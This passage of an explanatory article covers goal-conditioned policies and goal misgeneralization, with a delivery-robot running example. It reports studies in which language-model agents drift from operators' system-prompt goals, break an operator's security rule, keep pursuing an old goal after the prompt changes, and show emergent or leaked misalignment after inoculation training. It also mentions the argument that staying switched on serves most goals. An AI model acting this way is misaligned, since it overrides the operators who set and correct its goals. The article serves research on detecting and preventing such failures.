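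| Does neither the old task nor the new one | Demonstrations of the missing skill | Takes new recordings |

If the policy can't be retrained, only the two guidance methods can be used. An engineer should test several guidance strengths on both familiar and new goals, because a strength that improves the policy's behavior on one goal may worsen it on another.

After any change, the engineer should repeat three tests: the original tasks, new goals in familiar scenes, and familiar goals with their targets moved. LangForce did better than π0.5 on new goals but worse on moved targets, and ordinary guidance did worse on the original tasks.

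The delivery robot that trained only on trips to A belongs in the first row. Its data contain no right turns at J, so reweighting has no examples of that turn to emphasize, and guidance has no learned response to B to amplify. But its engineer has a planner that can compute the correct turn at J for every depot.

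## Language models that take the goal as an instruction

The operator of a language model usually states the goal in the prompt, the text the model receives as input. Standing instructions go at the start, in the system prompt, followed by the user's messages, results from tools and the model's own earlier replies. In the notation π(s, g), the system prompt is g, the rest of the text is s, and the action is the next piece of text. The operator can change the goal from "minimize emissions" to "maximize profit" by editing the system prompt, without retraining the model.

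But a language model receives this g in the same stream of text as the situation, whereas a robot's target coordinates have their own input. A later message can therefore look like another goal, and the stream always includes the model's own past behavior.

### Two ways of compiling an instruction

Suppose a language model dispatches the delivery robot under the system prompt "Send every parcel to depot A." To train the model to dispatch well, an engineer can keep the instruction in the input and include examples with other instructions. This method, called conditional training, produces a goal-conditioned policy.

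The alternative is context distillation, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) credits to Askell and colleagues (2021) and Snell and colleagues (2022). It trains a model to behave without an instruction as it would have behaved with it. As *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the method, one model plays both teacher and student, and only the teacher receives the instruction c. In a recent version, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student answers a question x without c, and training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence

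KL(π_student(· | x) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x))

at each token of the answer. If the teacher sends parcels to A with probability 0.98, training pulls the student toward 0.98 as well, but with an empty system prompt.

When depot A closes, the operator has no instruction to edit. They can add "Send every parcel to depot B", but this new instruction has to override a trained default, whereas before it would have replaced the old one.

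There are still good reasons to distill a prompt. *When Context Returns* (2026) points out that a long prompt slows the model, costs money and may expose sensitive instructions to users. *Doc-to-LoRA* calls safety and alignment prompts prime candidates for distillation. Distillation makes sense for rules that should never change, but is a poor choice for a goal the operator expects to revise.

*When Context Returns* also found that giving a distilled model its original context again can lower its performance. The paper proposes a standard called context invariance, which requires the output to stay the same with or without that context. A model that meets this standard could still respond to a different instruction, but the standard does not test for that.

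Ordinary context distillation needs a new round of training for each context. As a compromise, *Encode Once, Answer Many* trains a mapping that replaces this step for any new context. An operator could then change the goal by running the mapping on a new instruction.

### Where distilled reasoning fits

Many language models reason in writing before they answer. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Yu and colleagues kept a model's final answers, threw away the reasoning and trained the model to give those answers directly. This worked for several reasoning methods, though not for step-by-step solutions to math problems.

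*When Context Returns* treats reasoning traces, system prompts and descriptions of a game's state as one category, context that training can absorb. For an operator who wants to change the end, it matters a great deal which of them training removes:

| Removed from the input | How an operator can change the end |
|---|---|
| Nothing (conditional training) | Edit the instruction |
| Written reasoning | Edit the instruction, if training covered several instructions |
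| The instruction (context distillation) | Add an instruction that overrides the default, or retrain |

Distilling reasoning carries a similar risk to distilling a planner. If every training answer came from the same instruction, the model's direct answers may not change when the instruction does.

### Keeping to a goal over a long task

An instruction can lose its influence even while it remains in the prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set one of two goals, maximizing profit or minimizing carbon emissions, and each stock served only one of them. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent received news and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no direct order to switch.

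The drift score compares each run with an undisturbed one. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks when undisturbed and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. When the system prompt only stated the goal, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with profit as the goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 with emissions. Also telling the agent that this was its one and only goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

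A second experiment tested for terminalization within a single conversation. The agent's goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to pursue profit until a condition was met, such as the fund reaching a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's new investments never drifted in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters. Agents were more likely to keep polluting stocks they already held than to buy more of them.

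To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, and drift fell sharply in most cases. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. Drift seems to come more from agents copying the pattern of their past actions than from losing track of a distant instruction, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. The model's weights don't change during a run, so this habit disappears when a new conversation starts.

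In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, only GPT-4o mini drifted. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, some continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In a similar test with a hospital queue, most models recovered.

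Menon and colleagues also ran a counterfactual goal test partway through a task. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they changed the goal in its system prompt to minimizing emissions, sent no message about the change, and let it continue for 10 more quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons in writing usually switched.

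The difference between the two versions of Sonnet suggests that reasoning can help a model break with its earlier actions. But this is only one comparison, and reasoning did not help in every test. The messages contained arguments against profit before the switch and for it afterwards, so the failures may come partly from that pressure.

A model that readily adopts a new goal may still follow the wrong person's goal. The Gemini models, which had switched goals readily, usually followed the user when the user's message contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run.

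Goals trained into a model can also compete with the prompt. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row under a standing rule. One rule favored speed over repeated security checks, while comments in the code favored security. GPT-5 mini broke this rule increasingly often, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. It drifted little when the rule favored security and the comments favored speed. In the first case, the operator's instruction had stopped controlling the outcome, even though many people would prefer the more secure code.

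The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Researchers still treat drift as an open problem. Each step away from the goal can look reasonable by itself, so *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a second agent to detect and correct drift during a task.

### Inoculation prompting

An instruction can also affect what a model learns during training. In inoculation prompting, an engineer adds to the training data an instruction that asks for an unwanted behavior the data already contains. The engineer removes the instruction after training, and the behavior is then much weaker than if the model had been trained without it. Wichers and colleagues published the method in October 2025, as did Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) in *Inoculation Prompting*.

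In Tan and colleagues' simplest experiment, they took short math questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three versions of this data, which differed only in the system prompt. They then tested each model on general conversation without that prompt:

| System prompt in training | Language in the test | Capital letters in the test |
|---|---|---|
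| None | Spanish | Yes |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | Almost always English | Often |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | Spanish | Almost never |

All three models trained on the same answers. A behavior became a general habit only when no instruction accounted for it.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behavior less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose the original model answers in Spanish with probability 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. As in the earlier calculation at J, the training pressure is proportional to the probability of the wrong choice, which here is not answering in Spanish. The instruction lowers that probability from 0.99 to 0.05.

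Another experiment supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish, an association the model did not have before. The prompt "You are Bob." then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. An equivalent prompt for capital letters, "You are Alice.", had a weaker effect.

The method also works on more serious behavior, such as emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this misbehavior. Telling the model in the prompt that its code often has subtle errors also worked, but a very similar prompt with no mention of errors did not.

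### Leakage

The behavior is still in the model, and prompts other than the original can bring it back. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested inoculation on three datasets of bad behavior. The models behaved well in standard tests but misbehaved under the inoculation prompt, under harmless prompts of a similar form, and even under prompts with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs or including written reasoning reduced the misbehavior but did not eliminate it.

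Other tests found that wording can matter more than meaning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), negating the inoculation prompt often still produced misaligned behavior, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that requests for the trained behavior can fail when they are worded differently. In one setup, a model scored 90.6 out of 100 for using capital letters under the inoculation prompt, but 14.0 when other prompts requested capitals directly. The paper's modified method leaked less than ordinary inoculation in all 36 comparisons.

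*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that most strongly re-elicit the trained behavior put the network in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produces. Similarity between these internal states predicted a prompt's strength as a trigger better than similarity in wording did.

Some of the apparent benefit may come from removing a familiar prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports an argument by Riché and Warncke that a fixed training prompt can make any trait depend on that prompt, including traits the prompt doesn't mention. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the Spanish prompt did weaken GPT-4.1's learning of capital letters. But in the insecure code experiment, the prompt that left out the errors failed, which shows that the content of the instruction also matters.

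### Attaching behavior to an input

Inoculation shows that training can attach a behavior to an instruction instead of making it a default, even when every training example has the same instruction. Within that data, the instruction gives no information about the answer, so by the entropy bound it cannot lower the best possible loss. It still has an effect because the model has already learned what the words mean.

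A robot trained from scratch has not learned to follow directions, so labeling every trip "deliver to A" would not teach it that the left turn at J depends on the label. A pretrained model that already follows directions might learn the turn as a response to the instruction. This is a reason to keep the instruction in the input during distillation.

Leakage is a particular concern when the goal changes, because a new goal often differs from the old one by a single word. "Deliver to B" might trigger the behavior learned for "deliver to A". The inoculation experiments did not test this kind of edit, but their results with opposite and negated prompts suggest that leakage could occur here too. Training on both instructions, each with its own correct turn, addresses this risk more directly than a single fixed prompt can.

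### Instructions as evidence of the end

Even a model that follows every instruction exactly can miss what the operator wants, because people leave things out. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, so in these terms g is strong evidence of the end but not the end itself.

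If the dispatcher's instruction is "Send every parcel to depot A" and a notice reports that A has closed, a literal policy keeps sending parcels there. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should notice the problem and raise it, but should not quietly choose a new destination based on its own theory of what the manager wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for hard cases.

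The goal drift tests contain such hard cases. A pension trustee's email asking for higher returns is also evidence of what people want, and a model that considers such evidence has to judge whether the trustee has the authority to change the fund's goal. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new ways to train them on its values.

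## Whether a goal input keeps means from becoming ends

A robot that always heads for the right depot may still pursue a useless means on the way. Suppose some rooms in the building are locked and the key hangs in a side room. If the robot fetches the key even when every door on its route is open, fetching it has become an end in itself. A test that records only whether the parcel arrives would not detect this.

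### The cost of a useless key

The best argument that a goal input keeps means from becoming ends is based on the penalty for extra steps. Suppose training uses ten ends equally often, the robot loses one point per step, and fetching the key takes five extra steps.

If all ten ends need the key, a robot that always fetches it earns the same reward as one that fetches it only when the end requires it. The goal input therefore does nothing to prevent fetching the key from becoming an end in itself.

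If three of the ten ends don't need the key, always fetching it adds five steps to each of those trips, an average of 3 × 5 / 10 = 1.5 extra steps per episode. Never fetching it is worse, because the other seven trips then fail. The best policy fetches the key only for the seven ends that need it, and it must use its goal to do that.

Distillation creates the same pressure. The planner also fetches the key for seven ends and skips it for three, so a network that ignores the goal cannot predict the planner's choice at the side room:

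| Training ends that don't need the key | Average cost of always fetching it | Bits the goal saves at the side room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 steps | 0 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.5 steps | 0.47 |
| 3 of 10 | 1.5 steps | 0.88 |
| 5 of 10 | 2.5 steps | 1 |

The pressure is stronger if carrying the key does harm. If it also set off an alarm on one of those three trips, with a 50-point penalty, always fetching the key would lower the score by an average of 6.5 points per episode.

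A small loss in return may not stop a policy from always pursuing the means, because training rarely finds the very best policy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. With returns scaled from 0 to 1, a policy that always pursues the means loses at most α on average, where α is the share of training situations in which pursuing the means can conflict with the end. If training stops within ε of the best return, and α is no larger than ε, it can therefore stop at such a policy. The theorem shows only that this is possible. If only one end in 100 didn't need the key, always fetching it would add an average of 0.05 steps per episode, which would be easy to miss.

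### Agents that kept the means

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. The best-known experiments on it used agents without a goal input.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on the keys-and-chests task described earlier, using mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

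They also used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 *CoinRun* test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but this is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin, because a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent probably did slightly better because it avoided hazards. In one level, it kept jumping against the far wall with the coin behind it.

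In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent kept pursuing a means after it had stopped being useful in that episode. The agent earned reward for apples and lost reward when a monster caught it. Picking up a shield earned nothing, but a shielded agent destroyed the next monster that touched it. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed them all, then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. Another agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters. Once the monsters were gone, it picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

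In each of these tasks, the remedy was to train the agent in situations where pursuing the means did not achieve the end. The share of such situations needed depends on the task. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of keys and chests, ordinary training failed until these situations made up about 10% of levels. The same was true of a maze where the reward, a piece of cheese, was usually in one corner. In a third task, 1% was enough.

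Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a method that needs fewer levels that separate the two goals. A second program selects training levels where the agent's return is furthest below the best possible return, a gap called regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the program keeps selecting those levels. In the corner maze, this method prevented the failure when only 1% of the original levels separated the two goals.

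The method depends on knowing the best possible return. One version estimated it from the agent's own best scores and did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task, where the agent seldom scored well when chests were rare. The most advanced version computed the best return exactly and worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested. An engineer distilling a planner can readily use this idea, because the planner's solution gives a good estimate of the best return.

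### What carries over to a policy with a goal input

The argument above applies to any policy trained on varied ends, but the percentages may not carry over. In CoinRun, the coin is visible on the screen, so an agent can learn to seek it from the scene alone. A goal-conditioned policy has to learn from g whether the key matters, and many trained policies underuse g, so it may need a larger share of training ends that don't require the key.

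In the keys-and-chests experiment, only the supply of keys changed, so a goal input could not have signaled the change. It could have helped only indirectly, if training with other goals had taught the agent that keys are worth fetching only when something is locked.

Checking the value function for the problem is not enough when a separate network chooses the actions. In CoinRun, the value function gave the highest value to positions next to the final wall. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the policy ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. So the policy may still fetch the key even if the value function assigns the key no value for the current goal.

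Direct evidence from conditioned systems is limited. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression with two unknown variables. Each example included questions about both values before the answer. The prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. When the expression was 6 + 2, Gopher first produced the question "What's 6?" Such questions had served the goal in every example, but Gopher produced a useless one here even though the prompt stated the goal.

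*Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn et al., 2023) studied a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, often for no clear reason.

No one seems to have run the most informative experiment yet, which would be to train a goal-conditioned policy on many ends, most of which share a means, and then give it a new end that makes the means useless or harmful. The experiment with Unicorn, the agent that collected about two keys per chest when its goal was a chest, came close. But all four of Unicorn's goals required a key, so the experiment couldn't test whether the agent would leave a useless key behind.

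### How a small mistake can become a large one

Even a slight tendency to value the means can matter a great deal. The model by Marklund and colleagues mentioned earlier has three states, which can be described in terms of keys and chests. The agent waits, gets a key, then opens a chest and returns to waiting. It loses 1 point for each step it holds a key and gains M points for opening a chest. At each step of waiting, it has only a small chance ε of getting a key. Once it has a key, it can use the key or keep holding it.

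If M = 20 and the average wait is 98 steps, an agent that uses every key earns −1 + 20 = 19 points per 100 steps, or 0.19 per step. An agent that holds a key forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Now suppose someone trains the agent on a slightly wrong reward, made of 90% true reward and 10% value. A state's value here is how much better it is to be there than to be waiting, if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards:

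| State | True reward | Value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holding a key | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Opening a chest | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

Under the mixed reward, holding the key forever earns 0.96 per step and using every key earns only about 0.21, so the best policy never opens a chest. With these numbers, the best policy switches to holding the key once value makes up about 6% of the mixture. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has the same effect if M is large enough and ε small enough.

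This happens because the agent cannot often reach the rewarding state in its environment, but can stay as long as it likes in a state that is valuable only for what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent that learned the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward function fitted to human feedback. Getting the key requires climbing a ladder, and the learned reward was high near the top, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

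A program can learn such rewards from people's choices between short recordings. People may prefer a recording that ends with the agent holding a key because they expect the agent to open a chest next. If each recording shows a single step, and people choose according to reward plus expected future reward, a standard learning method recovers the value function instead of the reward.

A goal input does not correct this mistake if the reward for every training end contains it. The engineer can keep this mistake out of the reward by having a program check directly whether the end has been achieved, for example whether the parcel is in B.

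The model concerns a wrong reward, so it is only an analogy for a policy that learned the wrong thing from a correct reward. But it suggests that the harm a habit does in training is a poor guide to the harm it can do later. A robot whose tendency to seek keys added 0.05 steps per episode in training might never finish a delivery in a building where it could always find another key.

### Where the protection runs out

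Some means serve almost every end. Marklund and colleagues cite the long-standing argument that staying switched on is useful for most goals, because an agent that is off cannot achieve them. Adding more deliveries to the training set would only give the robot more practice at staying on. The engineer has to add ends that staying on doesn't serve, such as "return to the dock and switch off".

A planner can help find the means that all the training ends share. The engineer has it solve every training end, lists the steps that occur in every solution, and for each of those steps adds an end that is better served without it. But the solutions may share something that nobody would list as a step, such as always staying on the ground floor. Selecting situations by regret does not help if none of the available situations separates the means from the end.

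A policy can also pursue the goal it is given by an outdated means. The π0 models reached for the place where a named object used to be, and a robot that needs a key could likewise go to the hook where it used to hang. Varying the goals in training doesn't prevent this, so the key's location has to vary too.

If the goal format cannot express the new end, the policy has no way to tell that the key has become useless.

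Finally, the operator might leave the goal blank or enter one unlike any in training. The policy will still act, quite possibly by doing whatever was right most often in training, which for the ten ends above is fetching the key. An engineer can instead train the policy to wait or ask for clarification. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Nguyen, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) explores letting an agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations.

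Armstrong and colleagues tested one way to use such help in CoinRun. Their proprietary program used unlabeled images from the new levels to produce two candidate goals: getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. When a person chose between them, the agent trained further on the chosen goal and got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without a person's choice, the agent pursued both goals and got the coin in 65.42%. Gopher's redundant question shows that asking can also become a useless habit, so training should include cases where the goal is clear and asking wastes time.

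### What success at many goals implies

A policy that succeeds at enough different goals must contain information about how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for goals made of up to n subgoals in sequence, such as "reach J, then the elevator, then B". Suppose that for every such goal, the policy's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then anyone who can query the policy can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

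√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If a freight elevator reaches B with probability 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for n = 11 and 0.06 for n = 101. The theorem assumes that the robot can always get back to try again.

The estimate comes from giving the policy a choice between two tasks. For example, the robot might have to ride the elevator 100 times and use its first action to choose whether success means reaching B at most k times or more than k times. A competent policy chooses "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" when k is about 20, which shows that P is about 0.2. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to policies that act partly at random and to partly observable environments.

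A policy that is competent at many long goals but fetches a useless key probably has the information it needs to avoid the mistake. But Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model of the environment, not that it uses the model to plan. Also, under the theorem's standard of competence, a goal such as "eventually reach B" counts as achieved however long the trip takes, so a robot that always fetched the key first could still have a perfect score.

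The theorem has two further limits. A policy that is optimal only for goals one step ahead need not contain such a model. Adapting to a changed environment also requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one, so a robot that can reach new destinations may still fail when the locks change.

### Planning or retraining instead

The two main alternatives to a goal input are to keep the planner running and to retrain the policy after each change:

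| Approach | Cost of a new end | How a useless means can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Goal input | None after training, if the training ends were varied enough | All the training ends needed it, or the policy underuses its goal |
| Planning at run time | No training, but slower decisions throughout | The score that the planner maximizes rewards it |
| Retraining | A new training run | The policy still values what it learned before |

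A planner checks for each trip whether the key is needed, so it doesn't fetch the key out of habit. However, planning is slow, and the quality of the plans depends on the scoring. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the scoring is systematically biased, improving the planner's model of the world can make it pursue the wrong goal more competently. With the mixed reward above, a better planner would just be better at getting and keeping a key.

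Some planners also generate their own intermediate targets, which may be impossible to reach. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* adds an estimator that can reject such targets.

Retraining takes a lot of time and work if the end changes often. Langosco and colleagues' training runs each took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, retraining for a new end every week would take 1,560 hours a year, plus the work of preparing new rewards or recordings.

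Retraining an existing policy may also leave old preferences in place. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, then retrained copies of them on a second object. When given a choice between pairs of objects, the retrained agents still favored features of the first object, even ones the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, retraining strengthened the preference for it, and the second object's new feature gained much less value than it otherwise would have. Training from scratch avoids this problem but gives up whatever the old policy had learned.

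A goal input is therefore most useful when the end changes often and the engineer can foresee the kinds of change. If changes are rare or hard to foresee, planning is safer, provided the robot has time to wait for the planner. The engineer can also use both, by having the planner solve a few trips after each change of end and checking whether the policy's routes include steps that the planner's do not.

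### An acceptance procedure

Before relying on a goal-conditioned policy, an engineer can test whether it stops using a means that no longer serves its end. The new ends in steps 3 and 4 should not appear in training, because otherwise the policy may only have learned the right answer for those ends.

1. **Choose a means.** Have the planner solve the training ends and pick a step that most of the solutions include, such as fetching the key.
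2. **Check that the policy uses it when needed.** Give the policy an end behind a locked door. A policy that never fetches the key would pass the remaining steps for the wrong reason.
3. **Make it useless.** Keep the building and starting point the same, and change only the end, to one that doesn't need the key. The key should be several steps off the shortest route, so that fetching it has a clear cost. Repeat the test without the key, to see how often the robot enters the side room anyway.
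4. **Make it harmful.** Choose an end that the robot cannot reach while carrying the key, for example because a gate locks when it detects one. The policy must have had a chance to learn what the gate does, or a failure may only show ignorance.
5. **Change the end late.** Repeat steps 3 and 4, but switch the goal after the robot has set off for the key.
6. **Change the building.** Keep the end from step 2 and unlock the door. The goal input is now the same as before, so the policy has to notice the change for itself.

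In every run, the engineer should record both whether the robot fetched the key and where it went:

| Behavior after the change of end | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Skips the key and reaches the new end | The policy treats the key as a means |
| Fetches the key, then reaches the new end | The policy uses its goal, but has terminalized the key |
| Fetches the key, then goes to the old end | The policy ignores its goal |
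| Fetches a useless key but skips a harmful one | The policy has a habit that gives way when the cost is high |
| Skips the key but doesn't reach the new end | The policy may lack a skill |

In the closest published test, Arghal and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid toward a goal stated in its prompt. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. This corresponds to step 6, because the building changed while the end stayed the same. They did not test whether the model would leave the key behind if taking it prevented success.

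If a robot skips the useless key in 59 independent runs out of 59, the engineer can be 95% confident that it fetches the key less than 5% of the time in that situation. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. Fetching a harmful key can be far worse than making a detour, so step 4 should get the larger share of the runs.
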